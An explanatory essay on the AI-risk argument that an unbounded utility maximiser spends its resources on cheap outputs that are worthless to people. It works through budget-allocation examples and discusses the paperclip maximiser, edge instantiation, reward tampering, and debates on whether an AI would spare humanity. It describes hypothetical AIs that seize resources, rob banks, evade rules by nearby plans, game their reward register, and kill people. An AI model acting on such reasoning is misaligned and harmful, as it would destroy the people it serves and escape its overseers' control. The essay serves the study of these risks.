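# Utility maximisation and saturation: why an unbounded optimiser can prefer cheap, worthless outputs

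## The claim and the terms it needs

A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes, and a utility maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest utility on average. If its resources are limited, it puts each unit where it adds the most utility. If one of the things it values keeps adding utility however much of it there is, that thing may end up with almost all the resources, and it may be worthless to people. Writers on AI risk have used this argument since the early 2000s to explain how a machine could do great harm without malice or errors in reasoning. Most readers know it as the story of the paperclip maximiser.

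"Worthless" in this argument always means worthless to people. The agent ranks the cheap output highly, and by its own ranking it spends well.

### Origins

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He chose paperclips as an example of "something completely arbitrary", to illustrate that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. In his scenario, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in the goal system, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

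The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* attributes the first mention of the thought experiment to Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list. The new name reflects a disagreement about the lesson. Many readers took the story to be about a machine told to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a machine that people gave a quite different goal, but whose internal processes settled on an arbitrary one, such as making molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. The argument about resources is the same under either reading, because it starts from the goal the agent has, however the agent acquired it.

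The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a more general reason why such an agent would seek so much. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is the drive to acquire resources. In the accompanying talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he named the resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and claimed that having more of them helps with almost any goal.

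Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, uses the running example of a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Omohundro points out that the robot therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, since nothing in its utility function counts against either.

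Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) restated the argument in terms of saturation in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but someone with enough oxygen doesn't keep stockpiling canisters. Most people would, however, take much more wealth or a much better world if either came easily. Yudkowsky and Soares observed that adding a satiable preference to an insatiable one gives an insatiable whole. Even if an AI could meet nearly all of its many goals with the output of a single nuclear power plant, one insatiable goal would still give it a use for everything else within reach.

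### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
2. It has limited resources, so whatever it spends on one thing it cannot spend on another.
3. Some part of its utility keeps rising as it spends more.
4. The cheapest source of that utility is something people do not value.
5. So, past some point, the agent's resources go to that source, and the things people do value lose out. Economists call this crowding out.

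The usual support for treating a capable agent as a maximiser comes from coherence theorems, according to which an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources and get nothing in return. Experiments with trained models provide more direct evidence about this premise because they examine what systems built by current methods choose. The experiments and the theorems could easily support different conclusions, since a theorem about ideal agents doesn't establish how closely any real system resembles one.

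Hardly anyone disputes that resources are finite. Even an agent with a whole galaxy at its disposal has vast but finite resources.

The premise that utility keeps rising is much more open to dispute. Omohundro bases it on the claim that more resources help with almost any goal. This claim is part of a wider thesis, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, that power and resources are useful to agents with very different aims. The leading arguments for power-seeking AI depend on that thesis, which the philosopher David Thorstad challenges in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Decision theory also bears on the premise, because it can settle what an agent would do if its utility had a ceiling.

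The argument also assumes that the parts of a utility function add together, so that one insatiable part makes the whole insatiable. If an agent's utility is instead the smaller of its score for paperclips and its score for human welfare, no quantity of paperclips makes up for a shortfall in welfare, and the agent has to keep working on both. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the addition a simplification of a reason that is harder to convey, namely that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push a little, but not too much, and build nothing that pushes harder". That is a prediction about what kind of mind training will produce, which algebra with utility functions cannot confirm.

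The evidence is more varied for the claim that the source of utility that takes the fewest resources is worthless to people. It includes theorems about objectives that leave out something people care about, thought experiments about edge instantiation, and cases in which trained or deployed systems found an easy way to score well. Edge instantiation is the tendency of an objective's maximum to lie at an extreme case that nobody would recognise as what they meant.

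Given the premises, the conclusion follows mostly by arithmetic, though how much of the budget goes to the easily produced outputs depends on the budget's size and on how fast returns fall elsewhere. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, in *Extinction Risks from AI*, formulate a much stronger hypothesis, that virtually any goal pursued to the extreme leads to human extinction, and ask which formal models could help assess it. The saturation argument covers only goals with a part that never saturates, and its conclusion about where resources go leaves open whether people survive on what is left.

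### Utility and its scale

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For an action *a* with outcomes *o*, the formula is EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · u(*o*). Suppose an agent assigns utility 0 to outcome A, 0.6 to B and 1 to C. Given a choice between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, it takes B, because B's utility of 0.6 is higher than the coin toss's expected utility of 0.5.

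If every utility is multiplied by 1,000, B is worth 600 and the coin toss is worth 500, so the agent still takes B. Adding 7 to every utility would not change the choice either. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, some utility function represents those preferences. They also proved that the function is unique except for these two changes, adding a constant and multiplying by a positive one. Only ratios of differences between utilities are therefore meaningful. In the example, going from A to B is worth one and a half times as much as going from B to C on any of these scales. The theorem does not describe the agent's psychology, so an agent can have a utility function in this sense without any number inside it that it tries to increase.

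A designer therefore cannot make an agent modest just by giving it small utilities. An agent that gains 0.001 from taking over a galaxy and 0 from leaving it alone will take it over. Similarly, an agent whose utility has a maximum of a million is no greedier than one whose maximum is 1, if the two functions differ only in scale. Multiplying only one part of the function does change behaviour. If the weight on paperclips doubles while the other weights stay the same, the agent will give up more of everything else to get paperclips.

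### What a unit of utility costs

A good can bring a lot of utility and still be a poor buy, because a utility maximiser chooses what to spend on by comparing marginal utility per unit cost. This is the utility that the next unit of a good adds, divided by what that unit costs. If u′(*x*) is the marginal utility of a good when the agent already has *x* of it, and *c* is its cost per unit, the ratio is u′(*x*)/*c*. The cost can be in money, matter, energy or computing time.

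Omohundro called a version of the spending rule the "resource balance principle". A rational system divides its resources among its subsystems so that the last unit given to each adds the same expected utility. If a unit would add more in one subsystem, the system gains by moving resources there. He applied the principle to storage for memories and effort for mathematical theorems, among other things, and the same reasoning covers anything an agent can buy. But it produces a balance only where returns fall as spending grows. If one good's ratio stays above all the others, the agent has no reason to stop moving resources to it.

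The squiggles show how lopsided these ratios can be. A steel paperclip weighs about a gram, and a gram of iron contains roughly 10^22 atoms. Suppose the agent's utility function counts anything of the right shape as a paperclip, and the shape needs only a thousand atoms. Ignoring the resources needed for assembly, the same gram now yields 10^19 paperclips instead of one. None of them could hold paper together, but an agent that counts shapes has no reason to keep making large ones.

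### Four shapes of utility

People often confuse four properties of a utility function that have quite different consequences. In the table, *x* is the amount of some good, and the last two columns give the extra utility from one more unit when the agent already has 10 units and when it has 100.

| Property | Formula | Ceiling | Gain at 10 | Gain at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | none | 1 | 1 |
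| Unbounded, with diminishing returns | ln x | none | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| Bounded but always rising | 1 − e^(−x) | 1, which it never reaches | 0.000029 | 2.4 × 10^−44 |
| Flat beyond a threshold | min(x, N), here with N = 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 |

Diminishing returns mean only that each unit adds less than the one before. They do not imply a ceiling. With ln *x*, each doubling of the good adds 0.69 to utility, whether the agent goes from 10 units to 20 or from a billion to two billion, so a large enough amount will pass any level one cares to name. (The logarithm falls without limit as *x* approaches zero, so the formula makes sense here only from *x* = 1 upwards.)

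An agent whose utility has a ceiling may still never have enough. With 1 − e^(−x), the 101st unit adds only about 2 × 10^−44, but that is more than zero. The agent will almost certainly put the unit to some other use if it has one. Otherwise it will take the unit, because a maximiser prefers any gain to none, however small.

Only min(x, N) is fully satiable, because once the agent has N units, another adds exactly zero utility. "Saturating" is a looser word that covers both bounded functions, since each gains little or nothing beyond some amount. It therefore matters which one a writer means. Full satiability offers limited reassurance because N can be enormous. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI content with a single galaxy may still view people as competitors for it. Even one that wanted only a few solar systems would begin by extracting resources from the earth.

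### Proxy objectives and reward

The utility function in the argument belongs to the agent and may differ from what its designers want. When it does, the agent's actual objective is a proxy objective, meaning that it stands in for the intended one. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, will have an internal register that counts the games it has won. If the designers write the utility function as "make this register as large as possible", the easiest way for the robot to gain utility is to increase the register directly, and it need never play again. If they write it in terms of games that take place in the world, increasing the register directly gains nothing.

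Designers today seldom write such a function by hand. They often train a reward model, which learns from examples to score behaviour, and then train the system to score highly. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees a good result even in the worst case. But a model can have a low error on the data it learned from and still lead to a policy far worse than the best available. This happens mainly because the data shifts as training pushes the system towards high scores and into situations where nobody has checked the scores.

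Reward is the score that a system's behaviour receives in training. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that it is a mistake to treat reward as the trained system's utility function. Reward changes the system by making the decisions that came before it more likely in similar situations. A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin may end up with goals about rubbish and bins, and never consider the score in its decisions. Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly from reward without a model of the world, and he did not rule out systems that value reward strongly. Such a method could also produce a system that does its own planning with reward as the goal, so knowing the training method is not enough to identify the system's goal.

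The distinction matters because a limit on a model's score, though often taken as reassurance, does not necessarily put the model in the bottom row of the table. Suppose a coding model gets 1 point if its program passes the tests and 0 if it does not. The limit applies to the score, and the model may want something else that has no limit. If the model does want points, a million tasks bring up to a million of them, so its utility is linear in the number of tasks it can get. If it cares only about a single task, its expected score is the probability that the program passes, which more checking could raise from 0.99 to 0.999 and then a little further. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a superintelligence that wants only to paint one particular car red. It could always devote more resources to making sure that the car is red and to defending it against anyone who might paint it blue.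 In these single-task cases, a score capped at 1 gives an expected utility shaped like 1 − e^(−x), which keeps rising as long as any doubt remains.

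## How a budget is divided when one value never saturates

In 1854, the German economist Hermann Heinrich Gossen published a rule for dividing a limited budget between several goods. The rule applies to any agent that maximises utility. Filling in numbers shows when a good that never saturates takes the resources from everything else.

The examples below all use the same two goods. A flourishing human life takes 50 units of resources, and a token, which is a small object that is worthless to people, takes 0.1. The numbers are illustrative, and only their proportions matter. The resources for a life are the matter, energy and space it takes up, so an agent that allocates nothing to lives also has no reason to leave resources with people who are already alive.

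### The rule

Gossen's rule, which Omohundro applied to the subsystems of an AI, is that under the best plan every good the agent buys yields the same marginal utility per unit cost. Otherwise, the agent could gain by moving resources from one good to another.

Calculus leads to the same rule. Let f(h) be the utility of h lives, g(t) the utility of t tokens and m the budget. The agent maximises f(h) + g(t), subject to 50h + 0.1t = m. The economist David Autor, in *Lecture 4*, of a 2016 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, solves problems of this kind by adding a term for the budget, with a multiplier λ:

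L = f(h) + g(t) + λ(m − 50h − 0.1t)

Setting the derivatives with respect to h and t to zero gives two equations:

f′(h)/50 = λ and g′(t)/0.1 = λ

So λ is the common value of the two ratios. It is also the utility that one more unit of budget would add, which Autor calls the shadow price of the budget.

These equations assume that the agent buys some of both goods. If even the first life yields less than λ per unit cost, the agent buys no lives and the equation for lives does not hold. Autor notes that a consumer in this position would buy a negative amount if she could. Boyd (2022), in *Intermediate Microeconomics*, extends the rule to any number of goods, so that a consumer buys none of any good whose first unit yields less than λ per unit cost. He suggests counting the goods in a supermarket that one has never bought.

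The rule also assumes that no good has increasing returns. If one did, the division of the budget that equalises the ratios could be the worst instead of the best, and the agent would have to compare whole plans.

### Both goods linear

Let a life be worth 100 and a token 1, however many the agent already has:

U = 100h + t

The agent values a life 100 times as much as a token, but a life costs 500 times as much. Lives therefore yield 100/50 = 2 units of utility per unit of cost, while tokens yield 1/0.1 = 10. Spending changes neither ratio, so the agent spends its whole budget on tokens. With a budget of 1,000, it buys 10,000 tokens for a utility of 10,000, whereas 20 lives would have given it 2,000.

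Even with a budget of 1,000,000 units, the agent buys ten million tokens and no lives, because the last unit, like the first, adds more utility when spent on tokens. Yudkowsky and Soares make the corresponding point that an AI doesn't have to choose between the earth's resources and those elsewhere, since it can take both.

Economists call goods like these perfect substitutes. Boyd shows that demand for them switches from all to nothing at a single relative price. Here the switch happens when a life is worth 500. The agent buys no lives if a life is worth 499, but buys twenty lives and no tokens if it is worth 501. A designer who set this weight slightly wrong could make the agent spend its entire budget on the wrong good.

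### Lives with diminishing returns

Now suppose that each further life adds less than the one before, while tokens stay linear:

U = 5,000·ln(1 + h) + t

An agent that has h lives gains 100/(1 + h) utility per unit spent on more lives. This return starts at 100, while tokens return 10, so the agent buys lives first. The two returns are equal at h = 9, so the agent buys 9 lives for 450 units and spends the rest on tokens. With a budget of 1,000, it buys 5,500 tokens, and the lives take up 45% of the budget. With a budget of 1,000,000, it buys nearly ten million tokens and the same 9 lives, which take up 0.045%.

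As Boyd recounts, the statistician Ernst Engel found a similar pattern in household spending in the nineteenth century. People spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, but they still eat, just as this agent keeps its 9 lives.

Utility from lives has no ceiling either. The agent stops buying lives because their marginal value falls and that of tokens doesn't.

If the weight on lives in the formula is k instead of 5,000, the agent buys k/500 − 1 lives once it can afford them. At a weight of 500 or less it buys none, whatever its budget, and at a weight of five million it buys 9,999. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether an AI would care about people enough to give their lives a weight above 500.

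### Tokens that saturate

The third agent has the opposite pattern. Its utility is linear in lives, and its utility from tokens has a ceiling of 10,000:

U = 100h + 10,000(1 − e^(−t/10,000))

Tokens again start at 10 units of utility per unit of cost, but this ratio now falls to 10e^(−t/10,000) after t tokens. The ratio for lives stays at 2. With a budget of 1,000, the agent buys 10,000 tokens and no lives, because even the last token yields about 3.7 per unit of cost. The ratio for tokens reaches 2 at 10,000·ln 5, or about 16,094 tokens, which cost about 1,609 units, and all further spending goes to lives. With a budget of 1,000,000, the agent spends 99.8% of it on about 19,968 lives.

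A value that saturates can take an agent's whole budget when that budget is small, so the agent's choices on a small budget can be a misleading guide to how it would spend a large one. Given 400 units, the agent with diminishing returns to lives buys 8 lives and no tokens, while the agent with saturating tokens buys 4,000 tokens and no lives. Anyone who judged the agents by these purchases would trust the first with a million units, but it would spend nearly all of them on tokens.

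### Goods that cannot replace each other

In the last example the utilities of the two goods do not simply add up:

U = √(h·t)

With no lives, this utility is zero however many tokens there are. The marginal utility of a life is ½√(t/h), so lives become more valuable as the number of tokens increases. Setting the ratio of marginal utility to price equal for the two goods gives t = 500h, so the agent spends the same amount on each. With a budget of 1,000, it buys 10 lives and 5,000 tokens; with 1,000,000, it buys 10,000 lives and 5,000,000 tokens. Autor works through the same function with arbitrary prices and also finds that half the budget goes to each good. In Boyd's general version, x^a·y^b, the share spent on x is a/(a + b) at every income.

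This agent spends half its budget on lives, but it seeks resources no less than the linear one does. Its utility rises from about 224 to about 223,607 as its budget grows a thousandfold, and each extra unit of budget always adds about 0.22.

Adding the utilities of two goods is not enough to make one crowd out the other, so lives are not safe here merely because the formula multiplies the goods. The sum ½ ln h + ½ ln t ranks every combination of lives and tokens in the same order as √(h·t), so an agent with that utility function makes the same purchases. (The two agents would differ over gambles. The one with the square root would stake its whole budget on a coin toss that paid slightly more than double, and the one with logarithms would refuse.) In Autor's worked example of such a sum, ¼ ln x + ¾ ln y, with prices of 1 and 2 and a budget of 12, the consumer spends a quarter of the budget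 on 3 units of x and three quarters on 4.5 units of y.

An agent that cares only about whichever good it has fewer of, with utility min(h, t), spends an even larger share of its budget on lives. It buys equal numbers of lives and tokens, about 20 of each with a budget of 1,000. Because lives are so much more expensive, 99.8% of the money goes to them.

| Utility | Lives bought with 1,000 | Lives bought with 1,000,000 | Share of budget spent on lives |
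|---|---|---|---|
| 100h + t | 0 | 0 | 0% at both |
| 5,000·ln(1 + h) + t | 9 | 9 | 45%, then 0.045% |
| 100h + 10,000(1 − e^(−t/10,000)) | 0 | about 19,968 | 0%, then 99.8% |
| √(h·t) | 10 | 10,000 | 50% at both |

All four of these utility functions are unbounded, yet the share of the larger budget spent on lives ranges from none to nearly all. Knowing only that an agent's utility is unbounded therefore tells us very little about how people would fare. We would also need to know how readily tokens substitute for lives, what each costs, and which marginal value falls more slowly.

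### The effect of relative cost

A more capable agent might find a way to make tokens at lower cost, for instance by making them smaller. Suppose the cost of a token falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The linear agent still buys no lives. The agent with diminishing returns to lives goes from buying 9 lives to buying none, because tokens now yield 100 per unit of cost and even the first life yields no more than that.

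By contrast, the agent whose utility from tokens saturates buys more lives when tokens become cheaper. It wants more tokens than before (about 39,120), but they now cost only about 391 units in total. With a budget of 1,000, it has enough left over for 12 lives, where previously it bought none. The agent with utility √(h·t) buys the same number of lives as before, because it still spends half its budget on them. Cheap production of worthless things is therefore bad for people only under some utility functions, and under others it frees resources for them.

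Costs can also rise with scale. Andrew Kao, a doctoral student in economics at Harvard, pointed out in a forum discussion that economists often use unbounded utility functions. Their models still predict finite purchases because they typically assume diminishing returns and costs that rise ever more steeply. Suppose the linear agent's next token costs 0.1·(1 + t/10,000) after it has bought t tokens, so that the cost doubles by the ten-thousandth token. After 40,000 tokens, which cost 12,000 units in total, one more unit buys only 2 tokens. With a budget of 1,000,000, the agent spends the rest on 19,760 lives, although it previously bought none with the same utility function.

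I wouldn't put much weight on this as protection.

Scarcity changes the agent's choice only if it makes tokens harder to produce relative to lives. An agent would make both from the same matter and energy, so a general shortage of those makes both harder to produce and leaves the comparison unchanged. Kao also considered a good that is worth acquiring at any quantity, even after accounting for other uses of the resources. The agent then acquires as much of that good as it can, and only the remaining resources go to everything else.

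### Which marginal value falls slowest

Tokens do not have to be linear to take most of the budget. Suppose both goods have diminishing returns and neither has a ceiling:

U = 5,000·ln(1 + h) + 100√t

With a budget of 1,000, the agent spends 59% on lives and buys about 12. With 1,000,000, it spends only 3.1% and buys about 622. The share falls toward zero because the marginal value of a logarithm drops faster than that of a square root, but the number of lives would grow without limit if the budget did. "Crowding out" can therefore mean that people get a shrinking share of the resources or that they get a shrinking amount, and only the first happens here as the budget grows.

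As the budget grows, the number of lives saved stops rising only if λ, the common marginal value per unit of budget, stops falling. When the value of tokens is linear, λ stops falling at 10. If the marginal value of every good falls towards zero without reaching it, λ does too, and the agent eventually buys more of everything.

Stuart Armstrong found the same contrast in a problem about uncertainty in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019). ("Goodharting" is optimising a proxy so hard that it stops tracking what it stood for.) A robot can stand on one of two squares. One possible reward function rewards each turn on the left square, and the other rewards each turn on the right. The robot doesn't know which is correct, but thinks the left one slightly more likely. If the rewards are linear, its best policy is to go left and stay there for ever. If both have even very mild diminishing returns,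 the best policy returns to each square infinitely often. The probabilities have the same role here as the weights on lives and tokens.

The result depends on both functions having diminishing returns. When only lives have them, the agent buys its 9 lives and never another.

Armstrong also argues that people's preferences are not linear, since a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. If that is right, human values look more like √(h·t) than like 100h + t, and an AI that had learned them accurately would not trade everyone away for tokens. But the AI would have to learn how fast the returns diminish, and a commenter on the post objected that this could be hard to infer. The commenter also worried that if an AI averaged over many candidate functions, those with slowly diminishing returns would dominate the average.

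Armstrong's reply was to rescale the functions so that the ones that never saturate don't dominate. For 5,000·ln(1 + h) + t, suppose the designers rescale each part to equal 1 when the agent spends its whole budget of 1,000,000 on that part. The agent then buys about 2,018 lives instead of 9, and the share of the budget spent on lives rises from 0.045% to about 10%. The other 90% still goes to tokens, because rescaling changes the weights of the two parts but not their shapes.

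### Whether one insatiable preference is enough

These cases are relevant to the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that one insatiable preference makes a whole set of preferences insatiable. The two writers add that messier, more complicated goals are more likely to include at least one that is hard or impossible to satisfy.

Yudkowsky (2024) had already made a version of this argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He supposed that training produces a utility function with a hundred uncontrolled pieces. He argued that at least one of them probably covers enough of the world that the AI can always do slightly better by using a little more energy. His reason was again simplicity, since a utility function is more complex if it is limited in space, time and effort.

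If each of a hundred pieces independently had a 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance of at least one would be 99.4%. At 1% each, it would be 63%. But nobody knows the real chance, and the pieces may not be independent. If training tends to produce limited goals in general, all hundred could be limited for the same reason.

If one term in an agent's utility function never saturates, the algebra supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. When g(t) always rises with t, so does f(h) + g(t), whatever f is. The agent therefore always has a use for more resources.

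An agent with one insatiable value is insatiable overall, but that doesn't determine how much of its budget goes to the values that can be satisfied. Suppose an agent values up to 1,000 lives at v each, gains nothing from any beyond that, and values tokens at 1 each. A life costs 50 units, about as much as 500 tokens. If v is 501, the agent spends 50,000 units on all 1,000 lives before it buys any tokens, and it still buys all the lives however large its budget becomes. If v is 499, it spends its whole budget on tokens and buys no lives.

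Oxygen is an example of the first case. A person with boundless ambitions doesn't give up breathing to pursue them, since the first breaths are worth far more than anything else the same resources could provide. Hunger is similar, and Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes it as relatively cheap to satisfy today. An insatiable preference gets what remains after the satiable ones are satisfied, provided that the first unit of resources is worth more when spent on them. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write of the universe's "remaining resources".

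Still, their argument has more force than this might suggest. The satiable wants they describe are the AI's own strange ones, and nothing guarantees that any of them concerns people. If none does, people keep nothing that the AI can profitably use, and the insatiable piece determines how much it takes. Extra linear pieces also make the threshold harder to pass, because the one with the highest utility per unit of resources sets λ, and a want for human lives has to beat that one. Armstrong compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions. Among many candidate functions, the effort goes to the few that are easiest to satisfy and not too unlikely.

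The allocation also depends heavily on the shape of the satiable part of the utility function. Consider what it takes for an agent whose utility is linear in tokens to keep eight billion people alive. If its utility from lives is flat beyond that number, it has to value each life at just over 500 tokens. If its utility from h lives is k·ln(1 + h), k has to be about four trillion, which makes the first life alone worth nearly three trillion tokens. In both cases, the agent needs a budget of at least 400 billion units to provide for everyone.

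## Thought experiments and analogies about whether people would be worth their cost

Given an AI's values, we can calculate how it would use its resources. That calculation doesn't explain why the source of utility that takes the fewest resources per unit should be worthless to people, or how much weight an AI would put on human lives. Most arguments on those two questions are thought experiments and analogies.

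### Edge instantiation and unforeseen maxima

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile. An AI could learn to recognise smiles from pictures, and Hibbard hoped it would produce smiles by making people happy. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with this goal would fill all the space within its reach with tiny molecular smiley faces.

Yudkowsky (2016) explains in *Edge instantiation* why he expected such a strange outcome. The goal specifies what counts as a smile but not its size, so the AI gets the most smiles from a given amount of matter by making each one as small as it can. For the same reason, an AI maximising paperclips would make molecular ones instead of steel ones. An optimiser chooses a good's design as well as its quantity, and it picks the design that gives the most utility per unit of resources.

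Vague wording is only part of the problem. An AI that picked at random from everything that counts as a smile might pick something odd, but it might also pick a smiling child. A maximiser picks whatever scores highest, which tends to be an extreme case. Yudkowsky credits the general point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. For example, a world with as many paperclips as possible has no people in it, and an AI that makes people as safe as possible leaves them no freedom.

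Forbidding one bad outcome may only lead the AI to another. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron, and its utility rises with the amount of water, so it floods the workplace instead of stopping after four buckets. The designer then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The AI builds small machines within that limit, and these build more machines, which flood the workplace. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, because once a rule excludes one extreme plan, the best remaining plan is often a similar extreme one. Testing may not reveal the danger either. While an AI is weak, pleasing people may be its only way to produce smiles, so it will look just as its designers hoped.

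Yudkowsky presented this as a hypothesis about most simple goals and patches. He did not claim that the problem has no solution. A utility function that covered everything people care about would leave nothing unconstrained for an optimiser to push to an extreme, though he thinks human values are too complex for anyone to write such a function down.

Edge instantiation is a special case of the problem described in *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia to which Yudkowsky contributed. A programmer considers some set of plans and finds that plan π₁ scores highest on a proposed goal U. π₁ is also good by the programmer's own standard, V, so building an AI that maximises U looks like an excellent idea. But the AI searches a larger set of plans, finds some π₀ that scores higher than π₁ on U and far lower on V, and carries it out. Edge instantiation adds the claim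 that π₀ will be found at an extreme.

The entry's main example is a proposal that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He suggested that the best and most moral goal for an AI was to keep improving its compression of what it senses. A good theory lets one describe many observations briefly, so he expected such an AI to do science and make art. In the discussion afterwards, Yudkowsky suggested a plan that would achieve more compression. The AI builds a device that generates a secret key, encrypts a long, regular stream of ones and zeros, and later reveals the key. Until then, the stream looks like noise, so the AI can't compress it. Once the AI has the key, it can reduce the whole stream to a short description. The gain in compression is about as large as the stream, and the AI can repeat the trick for as long as it has energy, using far fewer resources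 than a scientific discovery would take.

This example is good evidence that people can overlook what would maximise a goal, since a leading researcher proposed one in public without noticing. Arbital's explanation is that when people look for ways to meet a goal, they mostly come up with ways they would like. The example is much weaker evidence about AI systems, because it doesn't show that training would produce an AI with that goal, or that a real system would find the encrypted stream and be able to build it.

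### People as a means to something else

Schmidhuber also expected an AI that likes simplicity to love people, because people are good at finding simple explanations. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another part of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they meet this kind of reasoning remarkably often. Some people expect an AI that values beauty to keep us for our art. They describe xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, as planning to make an AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity, and so values people as a source of both. Yudkowsky and Soares test the reasoning on symmetry, because it has fewer pleasant associations.

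An AI whose goal was symmetry could get more of it without people, even though human bodies are roughly symmetrical and people make very symmetrical things, such as car wheels. It could rearrange the atoms of a human body into something more symmetrical and replace human industry with factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently.

Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the AI has some peculiar notion of symmetry by which human bodies do very well. The people alive today would still not be the best possible examples. The AI could repeatedly clone the most symmetrical living person, or engineer better bodies. It would store them compactly rather than let them run around, because that would leave more resources for making others. Keeping them free and healthy would use resources without making them more symmetrical. An AI that has to use human bodies therefore has no reason to keep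 the people alive today, or to let anyone live well.

The same reasoning applies to truth. An AI that wants to know as many truths as possible can derive arithmetic truths forever. Even if it wants the sort of truths that people tend to state, keeping people around and talking to them is a slow way to learn those truths.

Hens are the cheapest known source of eggs, so people keep them in enormous numbers. Factory farm executives care mainly about the number of eggs, and they keep hens in miserable conditions because that lowers costs. Breeders have replaced the hens of a thousand years ago with faster layers, and have bred meat chickens whose breasts grow so large that some can't walk. Farm animals may not remain the cheapest source of food. Several companies are trying to make beef without cattle, and Yudkowsky and Soares think there would be far fewer cows if people were better at rearranging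 atoms.

The analogy strongly supports the claim that being useful doesn't protect a creature's welfare. It is also a real example of Russell's observation, which makes it more convincing than any thought experiment. Farmers and breeders optimised for eggs and meat, and other features of the bird went to extremes that nobody had asked for.

The analogy with farming can't show that an AI would care only about what people produce. Farming shows what happens when buyers want eggs and few of them care about hens, which leaves open how often a mind cares about the creatures it uses. Farms compete on price, so one that spent much more on its hens would lose customers, but an AI without rivals wouldn't face that pressure. AI companies also train their systems to please people, and farmers had no such training to please hens.

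Some people object to how farms treat chickens and put pressure on the industry. Yudkowsky and Soares think this supports their argument, since the pressure exists only because someone with a little power cares about chickens directly. They conclude that an AI will keep people alive and well only if it cares about them at least a little. Their critics largely accept this, but ask why an AI wouldn't care even a little.

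### The price of sparing people

Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI completely indifferent to people would destroy them. It could take the biosphere's energy as well as the energy available elsewhere. If it left the biosphere alone but surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People who have just built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a serious rival. To the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows, Soares replies that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses exist because some people like them.

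Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment that the post contained no quantities. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone. Most of the loss from sparing people would come from delay. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month, during which the expansion of the universe would put a little more of it permanently out of reach. Another commenter addressed the rival superintelligence, arguing that guarding each person with several superintelligent AIs would take little energy compared with what human bodies use.

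Christiano argued that keeping humans alive would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more. A trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year. People collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and would spend more on helping aliens or respecting gods that they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought Soares should therefore have discussed whether an AI would care a tiny amount.

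Christiano thought an AI takeover had roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mostly for reasons other than indifference. AIs at war with each other might be unable to risk even a few days' delay, and a weak AI might have to kill people to win. Other AIs might want something that conflicts directly with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a data centre.

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay about sunlight argued against the view that an AI would spare the Earth simply because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light, so an AI that built a shell of collectors around the Sun would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a hole for us. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he is so rich. He could if he wanted to, but then his desire to give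 would explain the gift far more than his wealth would.

Yudkowsky also rejected the hope that people could keep their sunlight by trading with an AI. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they need 25 and 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, so it doesn't rule out that Freedonia would gain more by taking Sylvania's land. An AI could almost certainly make more of what it wants from the Earth's sunlight than people could offer in exchange.

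Yudkowsky's argument and Christiano's are compatible. The fact that people need few resources doesn't make an AI care about them, but it means that an AI that already cares needs to care only a little to keep them alive. Yudkowsky himself noted that the size of the solar system would hardly matter to an AI that wanted to keep us alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

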